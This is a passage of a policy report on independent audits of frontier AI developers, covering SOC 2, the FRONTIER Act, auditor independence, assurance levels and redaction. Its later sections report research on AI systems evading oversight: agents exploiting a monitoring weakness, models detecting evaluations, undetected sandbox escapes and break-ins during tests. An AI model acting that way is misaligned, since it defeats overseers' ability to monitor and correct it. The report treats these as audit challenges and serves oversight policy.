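One option already available is a SOC 2 examination, which technology companies commonly use to reassure business customers. An accounting firm examines the company's controls over the security of its systems. The company can also have the examination cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its data processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

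The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which publishes the SOC 2 criteria, has begun to offer this examination together with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. AIUC-1 comes from the AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's donors. According to Desai, the combination adds quarterly technical tests of the agents, run by the assessors. She calls it a promising step but says better methods cannot guarantee credible results if the assessors lack expertise or independence.

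A Type 2 examination of a frontier developer could give reasonable assurance about whether former employees lost access to model weights on time, or whether the company kept the logs it said it kept. The AIUC-1 tests could reveal that an agent sold to customers leaks data or obeys malicious instructions.

Neither part is designed to establish whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether the developer followed its safety framework before a release. The company itself describes the system that the SOC 2 auditor examines, so it could leave out the research environment where its most capable model is running. Quarterly tests are also too infrequent for systems that change so often.

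The package would be a sensible purchase for the cybersecurity part of the accord. A company that bought only this package could plausibly claim to have met the commitment to use an external auditor, even though nobody would have assessed the biological and chemical risks that the accord mentions.

### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would define much of what the accord leaves open. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules and license auditors. Licensed auditors would be called independent verification organizations (IVOs), as in California.

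The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, contains two separate audit requirements. Both apply only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Illinois.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered, by totals over three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
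| Question | Did the developer substantially comply with its own safety framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Auditor | A competent third party | An organisation with a federal licence |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| First recipient of the report | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| Start | One year after enactment | One year after the first licence goes to an IVO that can take on work |

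The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois law, including the undefined phrase "substantially complied", but it is stronger in two ways. The auditor would have a right of access to staff and systems as well as documents, and the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

The spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory that has only just started selling products and whose revenue would fall below the Illinois threshold.

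### The IVO's standard

An IVO would have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

This definition addresses the question that the accord leaves out, but that question is very hard to answer. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes, but at 3% it is $300 billion and the model fails. As Ajeya Cotra of METR has pointed out, there are no settled methods for measuring this kind of risk, so an IVO could not reliably distinguish 1% from 3%. The definition also does not specify whose benefits count or who should estimate them.

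The Under Secretary could make the standard more workable by setting minimum requirements for assessments. Each licence applicant would also have to submit its methods for approval. Until those requirements exist, two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer.

### Who would see the results

An IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it or negotiate the wording after seeing a final draft. The report would have to describe any material limits on the IVO's access. The developer would then have fourteen days to tell the IVO what it will fix, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether it considers those fixes enough.

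The IVO would also have to send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. This requirement is similar to AVERI's proposal for conclusions that expire. If the IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

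The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of an IVO's report within 30 days of receiving it. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction, and the Under Secretary would rule on it, after reading the unredacted report if necessary. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could also see the full report and the evidence behind it on request.

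The bill is less clear about the compliance audit. One clause gives federal officials only a redacted copy of the report, but another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. The sponsors would need to reconcile the two clauses.

A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued. Refusing an IVO access for 30 days could cost up to $30 million, far more than the penalty for a violation in Illinois.

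### Incentives for the auditors

The developer would choose both its compliance auditor and its IVO. The compliance auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The Under Secretary would write the rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest, and could license only organisations that had shown they were independent of the AI industry.

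Licensed IVOs would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be necessary, since few evaluators could survive a lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster, but the immunity also removes one reason for IVOs to be careful.

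The threat of losing the licence is meant to replace it. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. An IVO would therefore have a strong reason to put its warnings in writing. Trahan's office, in a statement on Capitol Releases, quoted a supporter who praised the idea of competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the bill, verifiers would be accountable mostly to the regulator and hardly at all to the people a model had harmed.

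### OpenAI's support and the bill's prospects

OpenAI told one of the bill's sponsors on 14 September that it could support the IVO requirement, according to Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs. Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), citing Politico, describes this as the first time OpenAI had backed a specific federal mandate for outside evaluators. OpenAI endorsed independent audits but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

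The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no vote. The bill's original text would have barred states from imposing new requirements on third-party auditing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois law among the statutes this ban targeted.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewritten version, which would leave more protective state laws in force. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill before the rewrite, so its endorsement does not show whether it would accept a federal audit on top of stricter state audits.

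If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That should help Trahan's version, but it may have to compete with a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure that Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

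At a panel in Washington on 1 December, a Utah legislator was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and a privacy advocate did not expect one (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, expected some progress but said that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards.

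## How the cases compare on independence

The audited company chooses its own auditor in eight of the ten arrangements below. In most of those eight, it also pays the auditor, and nobody routinely inspects the auditor's work.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Limits on other services, staff moves and length of service | Who inspects the auditor | What happens to a bad auditor |
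|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | At most three years in a row at one plant | Engineering colleges | Lower pay; the regulator could strike it off |
| US financial audits | The company's audit committee | The company | Most consulting banned; one-year gap before some moves; lead partners change every five years | PCAOB | Fines and other discipline |
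| EU platform audits | The platform | The platform | No related services for 12 months before or after; ten-year maximum | No dedicated body | No licence to lose |
| METR's reviews | The developer invites METR | Donors; developers supply free use of models | No outside rules | Nobody | Developers can stop inviting it |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | No financial interest in each other | Nobody | The audit clause sets no penalty |
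| California's register, from 2029 | The developer | The developer | No review of own work; 12-month gap for some former staff of the client; no job-seeking during the audit | A state agency, after complaints | Removal from the register |
| Outside evaluators under the EU's AI Code | The developer | The developer may pay | No financial, operational or management dependence | No dedicated body | No licence to lose |
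| European Commission's own evaluations | The Commission | The Commission | Commission considers contracts with AI providers over at least the past 12 months | The Commission | Dismissal if its independence is in serious doubt |
| White House accord | The company | The company | "Independent", without a definition | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments (bill) | The developer | Federal rules would decide | Independence from the AI industry; more rules to follow | A federal under secretary | Loss of its licence |

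An auditor may go easy on a client because it needs the client's money or permission to see the next model. The auditor's staff may have worked for the client, or hope to. The auditor may have helped build what it is checking. A rule that deals with one of these threats to independence often does nothing about the others.

### Money

Illinois, the EU's platform rules and California's rules for IVOs all ban fees that depend on the result. These bans stop a company from paying extra for a clean report, but the auditor still wants next year's contract. Other fields therefore limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Brundage and colleagues put the usual limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees.

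Only six companies signed the White House accord. If an audit firm's only clients were those six and they paid equal fees, each would provide 16.7% of its income, which is above both limits. A seventh client paying the same fee would lower each share to 14.3%, but the firm would need ten to reach 10%, and there may not be ten frontier developers to audit.

The firm could also take on work outside frontier AI. It would need about $670,000 a year from other clients to meet the 15% limit and $4 million to meet the 10% limit. The $4 million would be 40% of its income, a share that suits a large accounting firm better than a small specialist one. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit but do not propose a figure.

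A higher limit would leave the auditor more exposed to the loss of a client. If the firm in the example has costs of $5.4 million, it makes a profit of $600,000. Losing one client would turn that into a loss of $400,000 until it cut its costs. The limits also don't account for several clients leaving at once. If a harsh report on one developer made the other five nervous, the firm could lose far more than a sixth of its income. None of the AI laws compared here sets a numerical limit.

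### Access to the next model

An evaluator that takes no money from developers, such as METR, still needs their permission to access the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access later. Evaluators therefore have a reason to protect good relations with developers. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that organisations without ties to AI labs often cannot get full access to models and training data.

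Limits on fees do nothing about this. A legal right of access helps, but how much depends on who holds it. In Illinois it belongs to whichever auditor the developer has hired that year, so a developer can replace an unwelcome auditor. The FRONTIER Act would add fines for refusing access, but the developer would still choose its IVO. The European Commission is in the strongest position, because it holds the right itself and no developer can replace it.

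A private auditor would have some of the same security if it had a long appointment that the company could not end. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also proposes a protected channel for reporting interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop around for an auditor who will accept less access. But long appointments give auditors time to make friends at the company, which can weaken their independence.

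### Shared staff, shares and friendships

Few people can audit frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI probably employed only a few hundred people full time. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway. Many of the best-qualified auditors have therefore worked for a developer, or may want to.

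Many AI auditors own shares in an AI developer. Former employees of a private company often cannot sell their shares quickly, so they may still have a conflict of interest even if they want to end it. An auditor with $3 million of shares in a former employer would lose $30,000 if a critical report cut the company's value by 1%.

Brundage and colleagues propose that the lead auditor own no direct stake in the audited company, and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Shares held through an index fund would count as indirect, and the lead auditor would only have to disclose them. The ban does not cover shares in a rival, so an engineer with OpenAI stock could lead an audit of Google and might profit if the report damaged Google.

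People who have recently left a developer could still work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. This keeps scarce knowledge available, but their conflict of interest can still affect the audit's conclusion. If only one member of the team understands the developer's filters, the lead auditor will have to accept that person's opinion of them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor might be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They suggest making the lead auditor sign the findings, which has improved results in financial auditing, and Illinois already requires a signature.

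Cooling-off periods deal with job moves but not with friendships. A law can require auditors to disclose their social ties and leave readers to decide how much to discount the report. Rotating auditors can break up long relationships, and Koivula and Tlaie want this for assessors who work with a single AI company. But the field is so small that the new auditor may have the same friends as the old one.

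### Checking one's own work

California bans auditors from reviewing their own work. The US financial rules and the EU's platform rules ban many of the services that lead to such conflicts, while Illinois does not expressly ban any.

Auditing can be hard to separate from advice. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to suggest fixes for the problems they find, where appropriate. If the developer adopts a suggestion, the same auditor may judge a year later whether its own advice worked. The law probably allows this, since recommending a safeguard differs from designing it. METR faces a similar difficulty when Anthropic rewrites a risk report in response to METR's comments, though METR's separate reviews of the original submissions partly avoid it.

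This is probably the cheapest of the four threats to remove, because a ban on mixing advice with auditing needs no new funding. But the ban does reduce the number of experts available to audit. A specialist who helps a developer design its biological safeguards cannot then audit them, and few others may be qualified to.

### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to the auditee-pays model but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. By December, no American state had assigned auditors itself, though California was considering it.

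The most detailed proposal is Koivula and Tlaie's AI Assessment Fund. Each of the top AI companies might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so the smallest contribution could pay for up to ten.

The fund could start without a new law, and its income would grow with the industry. But a company that had joined voluntarily could leave after a bad report. The formula would also need to be changed, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company has little capital spending of its own, however powerful its models. The fund could pay an assessor but could not force a developer to give the assessor access.

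A compulsory levy would prevent companies from leaving. American listed companies already pay one to fund the PCAOB, and Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could support many more AI audits. An AI levy would require legislation, and politicians or regulators could later cut the budget. A levy on AI spending costs a developer the same whether or not it commissions an audit, whereas the surcharge on auditors' fees that California is considering would make audits more expensive.

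Insurers could pay for audits instead. An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants an accurate audit more than a flattering one. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured boilers. The association became the first TÜV, one of the inspection bodies that now test cars and medical devices.

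But a boiler explosion is a local accident, and an AI catastrophe could affect many policyholders at once. Insurance policies also limit how much the insurer pays. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million loses the same amount in a $500 million disaster as in a $500 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for an audit that would distinguish between them. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurance will not give developers the right incentives unless the law makes developers liable for the harm they cause.

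A regulator could pay auditors from taxes or run a funding pool. The auditors would then have less reason to please developers, but they might want to please the regulator. A government that buys AI systems, or is proud of its AI industry, may not welcome a damaging report. Business customers in high-stakes sectors, such as hospitals, could also contribute. They have good reason to want the truth about the product, but each would prefer that others pay for the audit.

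Even if someone else pays the auditor, the developer may still choose it. Brundage and colleagues do not include random assignment among their alternatives, though it was part of the package that worked in Gujarat. If a regulator picked at random from four qualified firms, each would have a one in four chance of being assigned a particular developer, so a reputation for leniency would no longer attract clients.

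A draw needs enough eligible firms, though. If one of the four has a lead auditor who owns shares in the developer, and another has no biologists, the regulator has only two to choose from. If the developer may reject one of those, it can in effect choose its own auditor.

The way auditors are paid and the way they are selected probably have to change together, since Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of the Gujarat reform to work poorly alone. If a regulator chooses the auditor but the company negotiates the fee, the company can refuse to pay for a thorough audit.

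### An inspector for the auditors

An inspector cannot remove an auditor's reasons to be lenient, but it may catch a lenient auditor, whatever the reason. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that would set standards, accredit AI auditors, check their work and punish serious violations. A government would approve the nonprofit's standards, but as a private body it could pay more than government salaries. The paper cites similar American bodies that oversee securities firms and the electricity grid.

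The proposal also tries to prevent anyone from controlling the board. Its money would come from several sources, and many of its members would come from outside both AI and auditing. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove members. This last part may be the hardest to achieve, because the board might have to read American developers' secrets, and the United States might object to other governments choosing who sees them.

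Brundage and colleagues suggest that the board could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This would be a stronger check than the PCAOB's inspections, which rely mainly on the first auditor's file. Repeating one audit in ten, chosen at random, would add about 10% to the total cost of auditing. An auditor that did five audits would have a 41% chance of having at least one repeated.

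The accounting profession's record is discouraging for the alternative of having auditors police one another instead. According to the Cato Institute, the profession's self-regulation had failed to detect or prevent massive fraud before Congress created the PCAOB.

The PCAOB's design is also in dispute. Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator* reports that Christina Ho wants the SEC to absorb the board within three years, which would put audit oversight under the usual federal rules on appointments, budgets and procedure. A similar board for AI might face the same demand. Moving it into a government agency would make it more accountable to elected officials but also easier for them to interfere with.

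Some states have considered overseeing auditors themselves. One version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission with two sets of standards, one for checking that an AI system met the law's minimum requirements and another for systems that went well beyond them. The commission would also have established procedures for suspending auditors, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a way to license auditors, and a bill could follow in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

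### Private firms, nonprofits or the state

Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private organisations, both for-profit and nonprofit, under this kind of board. They argue that a large and varied pool of auditors would encourage better methods and avoid reliance on any one organisation's judgement. But a competitive market may also reward leniency, so the plan depends heavily on the board and on finding another way to pay for audits.

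Hatheway prefers a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding from governments and philanthropy. The institutes would test models before and after release, publish their methods and results, and cover matters such as privacy as well as national security. They would have no commercial reason to please a developer.

They would still need access, staff and computing power. Hatheway reports that private owners control nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and researchers who rely on companies for it may let that dependence influence which questions they ask. Koivula and Tlaie point out that philanthropy is also unpredictable, and donors may have investments in AI.

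State inspectors can have a legal right to enter, and the company cannot dismiss them. The UK's AI Security Institute is a partial counterexample to the usual objection that governments cannot hire good enough people. Brundage and colleagues report that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which makes it larger than METR and Apollo Research combined.

Public ownership does not guarantee independence, however. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, relies on voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Hatheway therefore does not consider CAISI's evaluations independent of industry influence.

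The three groups already work together. METR reviews developers and also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. According to AISI, the UK institute, an international network of government bodies has completed its first best-practice guidance, which is meant to support outside evaluators. Cooperation spreads scarce knowledge, but a public inspector may have learned its methods from an organisation that depends on developers for access.

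Some of this disagreement is about checkable facts. The case for private auditors would be stronger if repeat audits rarely found problems the first auditor had left out, and if strict audit firms kept their clients. The case for nonprofits would be stronger if they found serious problems that paid auditors with the same access had missed, and still got access to the next model. The case for state inspectors would be stronger if compulsory access revealed things developers had refused to show anyone else, and if inspectors kept reporting unwelcome findings after a change of government.

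Planted flaws would allow a more direct comparison. A developer could remove an approval from a set of test records, or train a harmful behavior into a test model, and a regulator could see which auditors reported the flaw. If one group missed 40% of the flaws and another missed 20%, the regulator would need about 80 flaws per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Because there are so few developers, each audit would have to include several planted flaws. The auditors would also have to believe that the flaws were real, because an auditor who suspects a test has no reason to be lenient.

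## How the cases compare on assurance and public reporting

Even an independent auditor can give only weak assurance if it has just three weeks and sees only what the company offers. AVERI's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion, but a real audit often has the access of one level and the independence of another. The table therefore rates access, time and independence separately. These ratings are estimates based on each audit's published terms, and an audit's overall rating should be roughly the lowest of the three.

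| Audit | Access | Time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, October 2025 to May 2026 | AAL-1: documents and answers from staff | AAL-1: weeks | AAL-1 |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2: internal models with unedited reasoning | AAL-1: a one-month window | AAL-1 |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | AAL-2: internal code, documents and some staff | AAL-1: three weeks | AAL-1 |
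| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Below AAL-1: one internal report | AAL-1: weeks | AAL-1 |
| METR's automated R&D review, November 2026 | AAL-2: internal data and about 15 interviews | AAL-2: over two months | AAL-1 |
| METR's embedded team, from October 2026 | AAL-2, with parts of AAL-3 | Too early to rate | AAL-1 |
| Outside evaluators under the EU's AI Code | AAL-1 to AAL-3, "as appropriate" | AAL-1: about 20 business days | AAL-1 |
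| European Commission's own evaluations | AAL-3: weights, code and infrastructure | No minimum | AAL-3 or higher |
| Illinois, from 2028 | AAL-1: necessary documents | Yearly, with no minimum length | AAL-1 |
| White House accord | No minimum | No minimum | No definition |
| FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments (bill) | Probably AAL-2, backed by fines | AAL-2: repeated twice a year | AAL-2: federal licence |

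METR's early reviews belong at AAL-1 because they mostly assessed Anthropic's documents. One review also used METR's own measurements of Claude Opus 4.6, but METR had not collected them for that purpose (METR, 2026). METR's independence is hard to rate. It takes no payment from developers, which meets AAL-3's funding rule. But AAL-2 also requires accreditation and cooling-off periods, and no outside body imposes either on METR.

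To test OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to the broadcaster CNA. The researchers could read internal code that few outsiders have seen, but three weeks is short even for AAL-1.

The Commission has the best combination of access and independence, but it does not have to inspect any developer or spend a minimum amount of time on an inspection. Illinois sets a low minimum, and a determined auditor with a cooperative client could go well beyond it. California's register does not require audits to reach any particular depth. The EU's platform audits examine a different kind of company, but judged by the same criteria, they would reach AAL-2 on access and time and AAL-1 on independence.

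### Whether AAL-2 was ready by mid-2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues predicted that AAL-2 would be ready by early to mid-2026, but on the public record it was not. The closest attempt by mid-year was the Frontier Risk Report, which covered a single month. In September, the field still had no standard for a rigorous audit.

AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors. California does not have to publish the criteria for its credential until 2027, and the federal licence exists only in a bill. A confidential audit might have met every other condition without outsiders knowing. A few months later, METR's automated R&D review did get the access and time that AAL-2 requires. The forecast was slightly early about what developers would allow, and probably a year or more early about accreditation.

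### Whether a control exists, works and is enough

An auditor might conclude that a control exists, that it works, or that the risk remaining with the control in place is acceptable. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and readers cannot tell from the assurance level which question the auditor answered.

An auditor can establish that OpenAI monitors its own AI agents by looking at the monitoring software and its logs, but finding out whether the monitoring works requires trying to defeat it. METR and Redwood tried, and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators have not checked the fixes, so the independent evidence covers only the earlier system.

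Even a perfect test of the monitor would not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the repaired monitor stops 99% of dangerous actions and agents attempt 1,000 a year, ten will get through. Ten deleted files might be tolerable, but ten thefts of model weights would not be, so somebody has to set the limit.

Illinois auditors will mostly check whether a company has the controls it promised and follows them. Under the White House accord, auditors assess whether controls work as intended. METR's reviews and the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments address the risk that remains despite the controls, which is much harder to judge. An AAL-2 finding that a company keeps its logs can therefore be less informative about danger than an AAL-1 finding about what its model can do.

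### What limits assurance however good the auditor

The lack of settled criteria is part of the difficulty. Anthropic has warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", according to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model's score can depend on whether the questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. A model that refuses every question about suicide could do well on a test of refusals while failing people in a crisis. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about the same model, with no accepted standard to show which was right. Brundage and colleagues want someone to measure how often auditors with the same evidence reach the same conclusion. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much a result depends on the choice of auditor.

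Models also increasingly consider whether they are being tested. In one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. The figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and neither proves that it behaved differently. Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring an effect. In 43% of its transcripts, evidence from the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimates whether this awareness made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

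Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does, and it suspects a test in 96% of an auditor's runs. Only 20 of 500 runs could then reveal the misbehaviour. The auditor would expect to see two cases and report a rate of 0.4%, though the rate when the model doesn't suspect a test is 25 times higher. There is a 12% chance that the auditor would see no misbehaviour.

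According to a passage from Anthropic's system card that Ivanov quotes, Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but considered the result weak evidence because the model so often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. White-box access may help an auditor detect this suspicion, but the auditor still has to find out how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test.

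The higher assurance levels rely on continuous monitoring, which is also becoming less dependable. The institute asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

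Because models change quickly, even an accurate conclusion may not hold for the models a company has now or the ones it releases. METR's automated R&D review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July but came out 16 weeks later, when the company already had newer ones. As thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR had also tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. The test therefore probably overstated what the released model could do, though testing a different early version could as easily have understated it.

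Finally, an auditor can't ask for a record it has no reason to think exists. Anthropic's staff came across a fourth break-in by the company's models while gathering files for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as it had searched before. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and Anthropic reports no further incident of similar severity.

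An auditor could usefully recheck a random sample of that search, since a Claude model was looking for misconduct by Claude models. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so an auditor who asked only about tests built by Anthropic's staff could have missed them all. It helps to ask how the company searched, what it left out and which contractors were involved, but no list of questions can be complete.

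### What boards, regulators and the public receive

A careful conclusion is useful only to people who can read it. The arrangements differ widely in who gets the full report.

| Arrangement | Company or its board | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US financial audits | The board's audit committee oversees the auditor | The PCAOB can inspect the auditor's file | The auditor's opinion |
| EU platform audits | Full report | Full report | Report without confidential details |
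| METR's automated R&D review | About 100 pages | Nothing required | Redacted version, with notes on findings that depend on missing evidence |
| OpenAI monitoring test | 61 pages | Nothing required | Broad summary, with no notice of redactions |
| Illinois | Full report | Redacted report on request | Summary and redacted report |
| California's register | Full report | Information from the auditor during an investigation | Nothing required |
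| Outside evaluators under the EU's AI Code | Results of the tests | The developer's Model Report, almost unredacted | Summary, only where necessary |
| European Commission's own evaluations | Findings, if the Commission opens proceedings | Everything | Nothing required |
| White House accord | Reports to an independent board committee | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments (bill) | Full report | Full report at the same time | Summary and redacted report |

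Under the accord, nothing is published, but the findings go to directors. Brundage and colleagues want every board to receive the full report, because otherwise the managers who hurried a release might also summarise its audit for the directors.

How much the public learns from an evaluation often depends on a private contract. At Anthropic, evaluators in the middle tier of access can publish without the company's permission, unlike those in the lowest tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Two reports on the same company can therefore look alike even though it could have blocked only one of them.

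### Secrecy, disclosure and the redaction test

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It prefers to show the material to evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Confidentiality can also get an auditor more access, because a company will share fewer documents if it expects them all to be published.

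The case for disclosure is that experts need to check one another. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't examine. The dispute over METR's November findings supports this. According to thezvi, Cotra thought after reading them that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger its threshold for automated research. Anthropic redacted an analysis of what might slow progress that would help outsiders judge who is right.

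To test a redaction, the auditor writes down what a careful reader would conclude from the public version, restores the missing passage and checks whether the conclusion still holds. Suppose a monitor caught 46 of 50 planted attacks. Removing the description of how the other four succeeded protects the company without changing the reader's estimate of how well the monitor works, but removing the fact that four succeeded would change that estimate.

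If restoring a redacted passage would change the conclusion, the auditor can paraphrase the passage, weaken the public conclusion to match the full evidence, or at least tell readers in which direction the missing material would shift the conclusion. METR did the last of these in its October warning about Anthropic's withheld examples. The auditor should also check the effect of restoring all the redactions together, since omissions that are harmless alone can mislead when combined.

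METR used a version of this test in its Frontier Risk Report, stating that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This is useful, but it covers only the question METR set out to answer. For example, an insurer who wants to know how often a company's agents damage customers' files might care about a redacted passage that didn't affect METR's conclusions.

### What to disclose, and a specimen summary

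Canada's AI safety institute has drawn up a list that helps to decide what belongs in the public version. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the government department that houses the institute, proposes that evaluators disclose at least:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to
- the method
- the exact model or system, with its settings
- the limitations, including statistical uncertainty
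- any potential conflicts of interest

Evaluators should consider withholding dangerous data, techniques for attacking a model, and test questions that developers could train on. They can still describe how they built and checked a secret dataset, and they can give governments and developers more detail than they give the public.

The item on uncertainty prevents the common mistake of reading too much into small differences in score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its score on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so a score of 87 for another model is little evidence that it is better.

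The list is for evaluations. An audit summary also needs to cover the access that the company refused, the redactions, the assurance level and the date when the conclusion expires. For an invented company, it might read:

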